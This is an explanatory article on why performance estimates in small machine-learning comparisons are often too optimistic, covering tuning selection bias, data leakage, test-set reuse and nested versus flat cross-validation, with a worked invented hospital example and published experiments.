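# Overoptimistic performance estimates in small machine-learning comparisons: missing cross-validation, test sets and hyperparameter tuning

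## What a small model comparison measures

In supervised machine learning, a computer program uses examples with known outcomes to build a rule for predicting the outcomes of new cases. Researchers in medicine, chemistry, psychology and many other fields often have just one small table of such examples, perhaps a few hundred rows. They commonly train several kinds of model on the same rows, score each one and publish the best score. Standard software lets them do this in an afternoon. The published score often overstates how well the model will do on cases from outside the table, and the size of the overstatement depends on details that take only half a sentence to report in a methods section.

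An invented study makes those details concrete. A hospital team has a table of 200 patients, one per row, with 30 columns of measurements and a label recording whether the patient came back to hospital within a month. Half of them did. The team trains eight classifiers (models that predict a category) and publishes these results:

| Classifier | How it predicts | Correct, of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
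| Gradient boosting | many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before | 168 | 84.0% |
| Random forest | a vote among many trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows | 164 | 82.0% |
| Support vector machine | a boundary with the widest possible margin between the two groups | 162 | 81.0% |
| Neural network | layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them | 159 | 79.5% |
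| Logistic regression | one weighted sum of the columns, turned into a probability | 156 | 78.0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | the majority outcome among the most similar patients | 154 | 77.0% |
| Naive Bayes | evidence from each column, combined as if the columns were independent | 153 | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | a single tree of yes-or-no questions | 147 | 73.5% |

According to the abstract, gradient boosting predicts readmission with 84% accuracy and outperforms logistic regression. Gradient boosting was correct for twelve more patients than logistic regression, and its number of correct predictions differed from the random forest's by four.

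According to the methods section, the team used data from all 200 patients to fill in missing values and to choose the ten columns most strongly associated with readmission. It then scored the models by five-fold cross-validation, which holds each patient out of the training data once. The team tried 50 configurations of gradient boosting and kept the one with the best score, but ran the other seven classifiers at the software's default settings. It set no patients aside for a final check.

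### Data, settings and scores

Training finds a model's parameters, such as the coefficients of a regression or the split rules of a tree. Hyperparameters are settings that someone fixes before training starts. For tree-based models, they include the number of trees, their depth and the learning rate, which controls how much each new tree contributes. Ordinary linear regression has no hyperparameters (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*). Tuning means trying several hyperparameter settings and keeping the one with the best validation score. The pipeline is the whole sequence from raw data to prediction, including filling in missing values, scaling, choosing columns, tuning and fitting the final model.

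Training data determine the model's parameters. Validation data supply the scores a researcher uses to choose between settings or models. Test data are rows that the researcher sets aside before making any modelling choice and uses once, to score the finished model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that a subset used to decide when to stop training a neural network is still development data, whatever the paper calls it. A test set also becomes development data if the researcher changes the model in response to the test results. The invented study used all 200 patients as training and validation data, so it has no test data.

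The team's reluctance is understandable, because a split of 60, 20 and 20 per cent would leave 120 patients for training and 40 for the test. Each test patient would then account for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Most classifiers first output a probability, which a threshold (usually 0.5) turns into a yes or a no. On a small sample, a slight change in one probability can therefore change accuracy a lot. Wright and colleagues imagine ten patients, nine healthy and one sick. One model gives the sick patient a 0.49 probability of being sick, another gives 0.51, and their accuracies are 80% and 90%.

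The usual alternative is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. That curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. AUC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Baygin and colleagues observe that a model can rank patients perfectly and still put the risk at 10% for a group in which 40% have the event.

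### Three readings of 84%

The figure in the abstract could describe the one fitted model now on the hospital's computer. It could also describe the pipeline, meaning how well models trained this way on 200 patients from this population tend to perform. Or readers may take it, together with the 78% beside it, as evidence that gradient boosting is the better algorithm.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two examples to distinguish a trained model from the recipe that produces it. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into the machine, so it needs to know the accuracy of that classifier. A company that sells a mail program that learns each user's junk mail ships the learning algorithm itself, so it needs to know how good the resulting classifiers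 usually are. Similarly, the hospital that installs the readmission model needs to know the accuracy of that model, while a second hospital that plans to collect data on 200 of its own patients and repeat the recipe needs to know how good the resulting models usually are.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, put the distinction into symbols. Let $P$ be the population, $\mathcal{A}$ the algorithm and $\hat f_n$ the model it produces from $n$ training rows. Let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The error of the fitted model on a new case $(X, Y)$ is

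$$R_P(\hat f_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat f_n(X), Y) \mid \hat f_n\right],$$

and the error of the algorithm is the average of that quantity over all the training sets of size $n$ that the population might have supplied:

$$R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_P(\hat f_n)\right].$$

Researchers often confuse the performance of a learning method with the performance of one fitted model. They write that logistic regression performs well on a problem, but support the claim with the score of a single fitted model on a single set of held-out rows.

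A fitted model's error can be measured with enough held-out rows, but the performance of the algorithm that produced it is harder to establish. Luo and Barber proved that no test that treats the algorithm as a black box, only running it and examining the output, can support firm conclusions about its performance at sample size $n$ unless the available data are many times larger than $n$. They found a similar limit for deciding which of two algorithms is better. A team with 200 rows can therefore estimate how its pipeline performs at 200 rows, but it cannot be very certain of the estimate without further assumptions.

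The claim that one algorithm beats another can also be narrow, about this population of patients, or broad, about new problems in general. Dietterich calls the broad question perhaps the most fundamental and difficult one in machine learning. The invented study counts as only one observation on that question, even though it has 200 patients.

### Cross-validation in steps

Cross-validation lets a small table serve for both training and scoring without any row doing both at the same moment. For a pipeline with every setting already fixed, k-fold cross-validation with k = 5 runs like this:

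1. Shuffle the 200 rows and divide them into five folds of 40.
2. Leave one fold out and fit the whole pipeline on the other 160 rows.
3. Predict the 40 left-out rows and compute the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has been out once.
5. Average the five scores.

A final fit on all 200 rows then produces the model for use, and the five models from step 2 are discarded.

The average in step 5 estimates the pipeline's performance better than the final model's. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for linear regression by ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise. Given the feature values, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, so it can't be used to detect an unusually bad model produced by noise in the outcomes. Their proof covers only the linear case, though earlier authors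 had noticed a weak relationship between the estimate and the true error elsewhere. The models in step 2 also learn from slightly fewer rows than the final model, 160 rather than 200. Dietterich notes that researchers have to assume that performance changes smoothly between the two sizes.

Flat cross-validation uses the same loop to choose settings. For gradient boosting with 50 candidates:

1. Write down the 50 settings.
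2. Divide the 200 rows into five folds.
3. Run k-fold cross-validation for each setting, which gives 50 average scores.
4. Pick the setting with the highest average.
5. Refit on all 200 rows with that setting.
6. Report the highest average as the performance of the model.

Steps 1 to 5 are an ordinary way to pick a model, but step 6 has long been disputed. In the 1970s, the statistician Mervyn Stone separated "cross-validatory choice" from "cross-validatory assessment". In *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014), Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues credit him as the first to do so clearly, and they list reporting the selection score as an estimate of error among four common pitfalls.

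Nested cross-validation keeps the two jobs apart by putting the whole of the choice inside an outer loop:

1. Divide the 200 rows into five outer folds of 40.
2. Leave one outer fold out, so that 160 rows remain.
3. Divide those 160 rows into five inner folds of 32 and score all 50 settings on them, fitting on 128 rows each time.
4. Pick the best setting and refit with it on the 160 rows.
5. Score that model once on the 40 outer rows.
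6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores. This average is the figure to report.
7. To get a model for use, run the same search once more on all 200 rows and refit with the winner.

Step 7 produces a model but no new performance estimate, so the figure from step 6 serves as its estimate. Terminology varies between papers. Bates and colleagues use "nested cross-validation" for a different scheme of their own, which estimates the uncertainty of a cross-validation score, and Krstajic and colleagues found authors using "double cross-validation" in more than one sense.

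### What the nested figure costs and describes

The inner loops need 5 × 5 × 50 = 1,250 fits, and refitting in each outer fold adds 5. Baygin and colleagues give the general count as $K_o(K_i|\Lambda| + 1)$, with $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ settings. Choosing the final model on all the rows takes another 250 fits and one refit, for a total of 1,506, compared with 251 for flat cross-validation. Baygin and colleagues use a hundredth of a second per fit as an illustration for 100 rows. At that speed, all 1,506 fits take about 15 seconds.

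Computing time becomes a real objection to nested cross-validation when researchers repeat the whole procedure over fresh random splits. Krstajic and colleagues recommend this repetition because the result of a single nested run can vary a good deal with the split. They used ten folds and 50 repeats at both the inner and outer levels, which requires 250,000 fits for every setting on the grid.

Nested cross-validation produces one set of hyperparameters per outer fold, and these sets may differ because each fold runs its own search. Wright and colleagues used it to tune gradient boosting on real data from 270 heart patients. The search selected 468 rounds of trees up to 13 levels deep in one outer fold, and two rounds of trees with a single split in another. Both settings had an inner accuracy of 84.8%. In a small worked example from tidymodels, a family of modelling packages for R, the five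 outer folds selected a value of 5 or 8 for one random-forest setting, and the final search on all the rows selected 2.

Disagreement between folds over the best hyperparameter setting is mostly not a defect. The nested cross-validation estimate describes the whole procedure of tuning, selecting and fitting, and it applies to the final model because the same procedure produces that model. The disagreement does mean that the data hardly constrain the setting, so researchers shouldn't read much into the selected value.

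The final model inherits a procedure's nested score only if the researchers chose that procedure before seeing the score. Suppose the hospital team ran nested cross-validation separately for each of its eight classifiers and then reported the highest result. The inner loop would cover the tuning but not the choice of classifier. To estimate the accuracy of its best model, the team would need the inner loop to choose among all eight classifiers as well. With 50 settings per classifier, that means 400 candidates and 10,005 fits before the final search.

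### The faults in the invented study

The team has no held-out data, meaning patients who played no part in any decision. It did use cross-validation, so it avoided the crudest form of this fault, which is scoring a model on its own training rows. A tree grown until every leaf holds one patient is right on every one of those rows. A missing test set matters less when another method can replace it. Nested cross-validation can, and plain k-fold would have been enough if the team had fixed the entire pipeline in advance.

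The team didn't fix its pipeline in advance but tuned it on the same data used for scoring, so its 84% is the highest of 50 averages over the same 200 patients. Each average reflects both the model's real skill and chance, and taking the highest favours averages that chance has raised. This is selection bias, and picking the top row of an eight-row table adds more of it.

The team had also used the outcomes of all 200 patients to choose its ten columns before splitting the data. Every patient in a left-out fold had therefore already influenced the model that made the prediction. Nested cross-validation does not remove this leakage if it starts from the ten chosen columns. Repeating the column selection within every training portion prevents it.

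Leaving the seven classifiers at their default settings has the opposite effect, because skipping tuning generally lowers a model's own score. On the heart data, gradient boosting at default settings classified 67.8% of a held-out test set correctly, and Wright and colleagues raised this to between 79.9% and 82.8% with three tuning methods. The single split probably exaggerates the gain, since ten-fold cross-validation put the untuned model at 78.9% and nested cross-validation put the tuned one at 83.3%. The untuned figure is lower in both cases, and a paper that reports it as the performance of default settings has not inflated the score.

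Missing hyperparameter tuning can inflate a claim in only two ways. First, the models may get unequal tuning. Gradient boosting had 50 attempts and logistic regression had one, so some of the six-point gap between them may come from the search. Second, a researcher may tune on the scoring data without reporting it, by trying a dozen settings by hand, keeping the best and writing that the model needed no tuning.

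### Where researchers disagree

Few specialists would defend the invented study as it stands, but they disagree about which repair matters most. Krstajic et al. and Baygin et al. want the entire selection procedure inside the evaluation, with performance estimated by an outer loop or on an untouched test set. Defenders of flat cross-validation grant that its winning score is biased, but say that the bias is often small and that the method picks about as good a model with a sixth of the fits. Others think the argument over nesting distracts from leakage, which can make pure noise look predictable. Critics of published benchmarks tend to focus on the baselines, and suspect that a favoured model often wins because nobody tuned its rivals. The most sceptical view is that 200 rows are too few to rank eight classifiers, however clean the procedure, and that the order in the hospital's table depends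 largely on which patients happened to be in the data.

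## The case for evaluating the whole selection procedure

Cross-validation evaluates a training algorithm, so the case for nested cross-validation depends on what counts as a training algorithm. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, define it as a procedure that takes a set of samples and returns one fully specified classifier. Fitting a support vector machine with a preset penalty meets that definition. So does trying 50 penalties, keeping the one with the lowest cross-validation error and refitting on all the rows. The search uses the known outcomes to choose the penalty, just as fitting uses them to determine the rest of the classifier.

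Cross-validation gives a nearly unbiased estimate only when the entire algorithm runs inside the loop, without the rows used to score it. The hospital team ran its search outside the loop, so its 84% is an estimate for a procedure that starts with the winning setting already known, which is not the procedure the team followed. Baygin and colleagues likewise argue that researchers who jointly choose a support vector machine's kernel, penalty, number of features and probability threshold are evaluating a selection algorithm rather than one particular machine.

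### Assessing a choice

Krstajic and colleagues point out that *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) described nested cross-validation under another name three decades before Varma and Simon. Stone left out one item at a time in both loops and called this a "two-deep" analysis, since each inner score is computed with two items left out.

An error estimate can be too optimistic even when the selection looks very stable, as Stone's analysis of tracking data from 27 Earth satellites shows. Each satellite supplied one observation about the Earth's gravitational field, which physicists describe by a series of coefficients, and Stone used cross-validation to choose how many coefficients to fit. The leave-one-out error was lowest with eight, at 1.17. When Stone repeated the choice with each satellite left out in turn, the error rose by 39%, to 1.63. In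 25 of the 27 searches, the choice was still eight coefficients, and in the other two it was nine. The predictions for those 25 satellites were unchanged, so the whole increase came from the other two satellites, which had helped lead to the original choice of eight.

The physicists who collected the data had also chosen eight coefficients, but by comparing alternatives informally. Stone remarked that nobody could assess their choice in the same way without turning them into a "memoryless machine" and feeding it 27 datasets, each with one satellite missing. Anyone who tunes by hand has the same problem, because a search can be repeated inside a cross-validation loop only if it is written down as a rule.

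### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Suppose that $K$ settings have exactly the same true error, and that each cross-validation estimate is as likely to fall below it as above it. If the estimates are independent, all $K$ land above the truth with probability $(1/2)^K$, so the lowest falls below the truth with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K.$$

With five settings, the chance that the best score is too good is 97%. With 20, only about one search in a million would produce a best score that isn't too good. Varma and Simon give this argument without mentioning that it assumes the scores are independent, which is rarely true when settings are scored on the same rows. The argument also doesn't show how large the optimism is.

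The size depends on how far the largest of several random numbers tends to stand above their average. Let $p$ be the true accuracy of every setting and $n$ the number of rows. A single score then has a standard error of $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is its typical distance from $p$. Write the score of setting $k$ as

$$s_k = p + \sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,W + \sqrt{1-r}\,V_k\right),$$

where $W$ and all the $V_k$ are independent standard normal variables. $W$ is luck that all the settings share, since a sample with many easy patients raises every score. $V_k$ is luck that belongs to one setting, and $r$ is the correlation between any two scores. Taking the highest score means taking the highest $V_k$, while $W$ averages out to zero. The expected excess of the best score is therefore

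$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k s_k\right] - p = \sigma\, m_K \sqrt{1-r},$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normals: 1.42 for 8 of them, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50.

If a team compares 20 settings on 200 rows and each has a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 200}$, or 3.06 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best would exceed the true accuracy by 5.7 points on average, and the team would publish nearly 81%. With a correlation of 0.8 between scores, the average excess would be 2.6 points.

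If two settings have the same accuracy $p$, and $r$ is the correlation between them in whether each patient is classified correctly, then only one of the two is right for a share $2p(1-p)(1-r)$ of the patients. With 200 patients and 75% accuracy, that is 75 patients if the settings' mistakes are independent and 15 if $r = 0.8$. Neighbouring values of one penalty could easily be that similar, but 0.8 is an assumption. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports the agreement among 66 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would raise the excess for 20 settings from 2.6 to 3.6 points.

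An example in *Nested Resampling*, lecture slides from an introductory machine-learning course, provides a check on the formula. The example "tunes" a classifier that guesses at random and whose only hyperparameter has no effect. With 200 rows, a single run has an error of 48%, and the lowest error in ten runs is 45%. The formula gives an expected lowest error of 44.6% for ten runs.

The excess is largest when all settings have the same true accuracy. The winner can't have had more luck than the luckiest setting, so the excess is smaller when the settings differ in quality, and almost zero when one is far better than the rest. The standard error is also approximate, because the five models in a cross-validation share most of their training rows. The number of settings affects the excess less than the number of rows does. Going from 20 independent settings to 50 raises the excess from 5.7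 to 6.9 points, whereas cutting the table from 200 rows to 50 doubles the excess.

### A test set that picks the winner

The formula also applies to a single held-out test set. Suppose the hospital team trains its eight classifiers on 160 patients, scores all eight on the other 40 and publishes the highest score. If all eight classifiers are really 75% accurate, each score has a standard error of 6.8 points. The highest score will then overstate accuracy by an average of 9.7 points if the scores are independent, and 4.4 points if $r = 0.8$. Many readers would still accept it as a held-out accuracy, because no test patient was used to fit any model.

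| What picks the winner | Candidates | Standard error | Excess, independent | Excess, r = 0.6 | Excess, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on 200 rows | 20 settings | 3.1 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Cross-validation on 200 rows | 50 settings | 3.1 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Test set of 40 rows | 8 models | 6.8 | 9.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

*(Percentage points, for a true accuracy of 75%.)*

The team used the 40 patients to choose which model to publish, so those patients served as validation data. The team could have kept them as test data by choosing the model through cross-validation on the other 160 and scoring only that model on the 40. The estimate would then have been unbiased, though its standard error would still have been nearly seven points.

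Experienced statisticians have made this mistake too. Varma and Simon studied shrunken centroids, a classifier that pulls the average profiles of the classes towards each other, then assigns each sample to the class with the nearest profile. They note that its inventors chose the amount of shrinkage by looking at both the cross-validation error and the test error, which made the test set part of the training.

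Some of the most reused test sets in machine learning have remained reliable, which is a good objection to these concerns. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one holdout set, and a second set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. Mania and colleagues attribute part of this resilience to the similarity of the models, the same effect that the factor $\sqrt{1-r}$ describes.

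The size of the test set also explains a great deal. The ImageNet test set that Mania and colleagues analysed has 50,000 images, so its standard error at 75.6% accuracy is about 0.19 points, a thirty-sixth of the standard error on 40 patients. They calculated that, even without allowing for similarity between models, researchers could score more than 250,000 preselected models on it and have a 95% chance that every score lay within one point of the truth. That result doesn't apply to a hospital with 40 test patients.

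The guarantee also requires that nobody chooses the next model based on earlier test scores. For $k$ models fixed beforehand, the largest error grows like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. An analyst who reacts to each result can, in the worst case, raise it to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Mania and colleagues doubt that analysts come near this worst case in practice, but a team that adjusts its models by hand after seeing test scores can no longer rely on the smaller bound.

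### Predicting noise

Varma and Simon tested how much this mattered for gene-expression studies, which typically have thousands of measurements on a few dozen patients. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features of pure noise. No classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on new samples.

For shrunken centroids, they chose the amount of shrinkage by ten-fold cross-validation. For a support vector machine (SVM), they searched a grid of two hyperparameters by leave-one-out cross-validation. They picked the three most promising features again in each loop so that feature selection couldn't bias the result. They then refitted each selected model on all 40 samples and measured its true error on 20,000 new ones.

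The best cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the SVM, while the true error averaged 50.0% for both. In 18.5% of the datasets, the best cross-validation error for shrunken centroids was below 30%, which an unsuspecting reader would take for a real, if modest, genetic signature. For the SVM, Varma and Simon give two frequencies for such results: 38% in the abstract and 22.2% in the results table. The table's figure is more believable. With a true error of 50%, an estimate below 30% is nearly the same as an estimate more than 20 points too low, and the table lists underestimates of that size in 25.3% of the datasets.

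Nested cross-validation removed the optimism. For shrunken centroids on noise, it gave an average error of 54.2%, which is slightly too high. Varma and Simon attribute the gap to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be quite right for pure noise, where extra samples don't improve a classifier. A likelier reason is that leaving out one sample makes its class the smaller one, 19 against 20, which tilts the prediction against it. When ten of the 6,000 features did differ between the classes, the nested estimate for the SVM was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

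The total bias of a resampled score has two sources, which Varma and Simon call inherent bias and parameter selection bias. Inherent bias comes from the resampling method itself, for instance from training on fewer rows, and can make the error look too high or too low. Parameter selection bias comes from taking the best of several scores and always makes the error look too low. The two may roughly cancel, but a researcher can't tell from the score whether they have.

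The same argument applies to choosing among different kinds of model. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) combined ten classification methods with several ways of preselecting genes and a few parameter values, giving 124 variants. They shuffled the class labels of two real cancer datasets 20 times, so that the genes no longer predicted the class, and recorded the lowest of the 124 cross-validation errors each time. The median of these lowest errors was 31% for the colon data (62 samples) and 41% for the prostate data (102 samples). The colon median should be compared with the 35% error from always predicting "tumour", since 40 of the 62 samples are tumours. The prostate classes are almost equal in size, so chance there is close to 50%.

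Much of the drop came from the choice of method. The median error over all variants and shuffles was 43% for the colon data and 52% for the prostate data. When Boulesteix and Strobl fixed the number of genes and the way of selecting them, and varied only the method and a few of its parameter values, the best error was already down to 34% for the colon data and 46% for the prostate data.

With the real labels, they also cut both datasets to as little as 60% of their size. The lowest of the 124 errors barely changed, staying at about 12–13% for the colon data. Individual classifiers got worse with fewer samples, but their scores also varied more, which kept the minimum low. Someone looking only at the best score could conclude that a smaller study would have done just as well.

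Boulesteix and Strobl did not recommend nested cross-validation for the choice of method, because it takes a lot of computation and raises problems of interpretation. They preferred untouched validation data when the sample is large enough, which they took to mean roughly 150 or more. Otherwise they suggested reporting the best error beside the median best error on shuffled labels, so that the colon result would be presented as a reduction from 31% to 11%. This adjusts for however many classifiers the researchers tried, but it doesn't estimate the error on new patients. Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix later proposed a smoother correction, a weighted average of the errors of all the candidate settings, and extended it to the choice among classification methods.

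### When the search makes the model worse

So far, the problem has been a misleading performance estimate for a reasonable model. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that the search can also make the model itself worse. It traced both problems to the variance of the selection criterion, which is the score that the search optimizes.

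They distinguish two kinds of error in a criterion, bias and variance. A constant bias misjudges every setting by the same amount, so the best setting still ranks first and the choice is unaffected. Variance shifts the settings' scores relative to one another from sample to sample, and a search that follows the criterion closely will also follow these chance differences. An unbiased criterion with high variance can therefore choose worse settings than a biased one with low variance.

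They demonstrated this with data from a known distribution, so they could compute the true error at every step. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 rows and used four-fold cross-validation to tune a kernel ridge classifier on each. This type of classifier judges a new case by its similarity to the training cases. The average cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the average true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. This is overtuning, in which a search keeps lowering the validation error but ends with a worse model than one it found earlier.

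To see whether this happened on real problems, Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The RBF (radial basis function) kernel has a single width that sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The ARD (automatic relevance determination) kernel has a separate width for each feature, so it can ignore useless ones. Setting all the ARD widths equal gives the RBF kernel, so with perfect tuning ARD could never do worse than RBF.

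ARD usually had a higher test error than RBF. The heart data have 13 features and 170 training rows, so ARD had 13 widths to tune, compared with one for RBF. ARD improved the selection criterion, a leave-one-out sum of squared errors, from 42.6 to 37.0, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for RBF. ARD had the better criterion value on 11 of the 13 datasets and the higher test error on eight of those 11. It was significantly better on test data only once, on an image dataset with 1,300 training rows. Gaussian process classifiers, which Cawley and Talbot tuned by a Bayesian criterion without cross-validation, showed a similar pattern on the heart data, with test errors of 19.8% for ARD and 16.7% for RBF. Any criterion computed from a limited sample seems open to the same overfitting.

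They also measured how optimistic the reported score was. In what they call external selection, a researcher tunes once on all the data, perhaps as a "preliminary study", and then runs cross-validation with the settings fixed. Internal selection repeats the tuning inside every fold. External selection gave the lower error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them.

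Those gaps are small compared with the 12 points in Varma and Simon's noise data. The median is 0.2 points, and only two datasets exceed half a point. The classifier had just two hyperparameters, and neighbouring values probably gave nearly identical predictions, so $r$ would have been close to 1. Cawley and Talbot reply that the differences between good classifiers are also small. On the breast cancer data, three classifiers with internal tuning had test errors within about a quarter of a point of one another, whereas the optimism from external selection was 1.19 points.

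Another example from Cawley and Talbot shows how a biased protocol can decide a comparison. The 13 datasets came with ready-made splits into training and test rows, with 100 splits for most datasets. Many researchers tuned on only the first five training sets, took the median of the five values chosen for each hyperparameter, and used those medians for all the splits. Cawley and Talbot list a dozen papers that followed this "median" protocol, which originally saved a great deal of computing time when computers were slow.

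Three classifiers were practically tied when all of them were tuned internally, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08 over the 13 datasets, where 1 is best. Cawley and Talbot then rescored only the first, kernel ridge regression, with the median protocol. Its average rank improved to 1.23 and the other two each fell to 2.38, a statistically significant advantage that they call "entirely spurious". A paper that copies the figures for competing methods from earlier publications can produce the same kind of result without anyone noticing.

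Using the median protocol for all three classifiers didn't make the comparison fair. Kernel ridge regression still had the best rank, 1.54 against 2.23 for each of the others, though the difference was no longer significant. In a further experiment, Cawley and Talbot found that the protocol helped most when the selection procedure was least reliable.

Reused test rows explain only part of the median protocol's lower errors. Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment on artificial data with completely separate training and test sets, and the difference remained. Taking the median of five searches reduces the effect of a poor result from any one search, so the protocol scores a better-tuned model than a researcher with one dataset and one search would obtain. Even with clean test data, the score therefore underestimates the error of the procedure it was supposed to describe.

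None of this shows that flat cross-validation chooses a worse model than nested cross-validation does. Both end with the same search on the full data, and Cawley later argued, with Jacques Wainer, that nesting is seldom necessary for choosing between classifiers.

### The size of the correction today

Varma and Simon (2006) and Cawley and Talbot (2010) experimented with the classifiers of their day, but their reasoning is still in use. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), a study of life outcomes, compares many pipelines with five outer and five inner folds, expressly to avoid the "winner's curse" of scoring a pipeline on the same sample used to select it.

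Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026), in *EasyClassifier*, measured the effect on ten public tables of 149 to 2,523 rows, from fields such as medicine, political science and psychology. They split each table in half three times, compared seven classifiers at default settings on one half, and used the other half to find the true performance. They scored classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares classified correctly in each class. On average, the winner's own cross-validation score was 2.5 points too high and the nested score 0.7 points too high. The largest errors came from small tables. On a 183-row table about low birth weight, the winner's score was 63.8%, the nested score 57.5% and the true figure 55.0%.

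They also included a table of 300 rows with random labels. The best of the seven classifiers scored 55.6%, and nested cross-validation gave 48.8%. With 150 rows in each half, the formula for seven independent scores predicts a best score of 55.5%. This experiment involved no tuning, so all the optimism came from selecting the best classifier.

Nested cross-validation reduces bias more than it reduces the error of a single estimate. In the same experiment, the typical absolute error of the score fell only from 2.9 points to 2.3, because a nested score from a small dataset is still noisy. Krstajic and colleagues ran nested cross-validation 50 times on 79 chemical compounds, changing only the random splits, and the estimated error ranged from about 13% to 23%.

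A nested score describes the whole search, so, as Krstajic and colleagues note, two searches over different penalty values will generally have different scores even if they choose the same SVM. Nesting corrects only for selection. Baygin and colleagues warn that it can't fix wrong labels, an unrepresentative group of patients, or an outer split that puts related records on both sides.

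## The case that ordinary cross-validation is enough for choosing a model

A researcher choosing among several models only needs to rank them correctly. If tuning inflates every model's score by three points, the best model still comes first. Defenders of flat cross-validation grant that the winning score is too high, but argue that removing the bias takes a great deal of computing and seldom changes which model wins.

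In the hospital example, nested cross-validation needed six times as many fits as flat cross-validation, and the ratio grows with the number of folds. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, used ten folds to compare 610 configurations, each a complete choice of algorithms and hyperparameter settings. For a comparison of that size, nested cross-validation takes 61,011 fits and flat cross-validation takes 6,101. AutoML tools, which search through algorithms and settings automatically, have therefore tended to use flat cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley (2021), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, say that Auto-WEKA does so explicitly and believe that Auto-Sklearn and TPOT do too.

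The argument works only if the bias is about the same for every candidate, which is not true of the invented hospital study. Suppose all eight classifiers have a true accuracy of 75%, and the scores of the 50 gradient-boosting settings have a correlation of 0.8. Gradient boosting then leads the classifiers that had a single setting each by an average of 3.1 points. If every classifier had 50 similarly correlated settings, they would all gain the same 3.1 points and the lead would disappear. Most real comparisons fall between these two cases, so only experiments can show whether the biases are usually close enough.

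### A test on 115 datasets

Wainer and Cawley found no earlier study that justified choosing algorithms by flat cross-validation, so they ran one. They split each of 115 real two-class datasets in half six times, keeping the class proportions the same in both halves. On the training half, they scored 12 classification algorithms by five-fold flat cross-validation and by nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds. Each algorithm had one to three hyperparameters to tune.

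Wainer and Cawley chose the algorithm with the highest score under each procedure. Nested cross-validation ends with a flat search on all the training rows, so a given algorithm had the same final settings under both procedures, and only the choice of algorithm could differ. They then trained the chosen algorithms on the whole training half and measured their accuracy on the other half. The accuracy gain is the accuracy of the nested choice minus that of the flat choice, averaged over the six splits. The gain is zero for a split where both procedures choose the same algorithm.

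To decide when a gain is too small to matter, they gave each dataset its own threshold of irrelevance, based on how far nested cross-validation itself missed the truth. Let $a_n$ and $a_f$ be the algorithms that the nested and flat procedures chose. For one split, the threshold is

$$\delta = \min_{a \in \{a_n,\, a_f\}} \left|\,\text{nested estimate for } a - \text{accuracy of } a \text{ on new rows}\,\right|,$$

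and the dataset's threshold is the average of $\delta$ over the six splits. If the nested estimates for the two algorithms miss by 1.5 and 1.0 points, the threshold for that split is 1.0 point. Across the datasets, the median threshold was 0.41 points and the largest was 8.06.

They ran the comparison with all 12 algorithms and again with only the three that generally do best: random forest, gradient boosting and an SVM with a radial kernel. For those three, they also repeated the comparison measuring performance by AUC and by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that are flagged.

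| Candidates | Score | Same algorithm chosen | Median of gain minus threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | Accuracy | 71% | −0.1 | −0.2 to 0.0 |
| All 12 | Accuracy | 62% | −0.1 | −0.2 to −0.1 |
| Top three | AUC | 76% | −0.1 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Top three | F1 | 78% | −0.2 | −0.6 to −0.1 |

*(Gains and thresholds in percentage points, or hundredths for AUC and F1. The gain counts by its size, whatever its sign.)*

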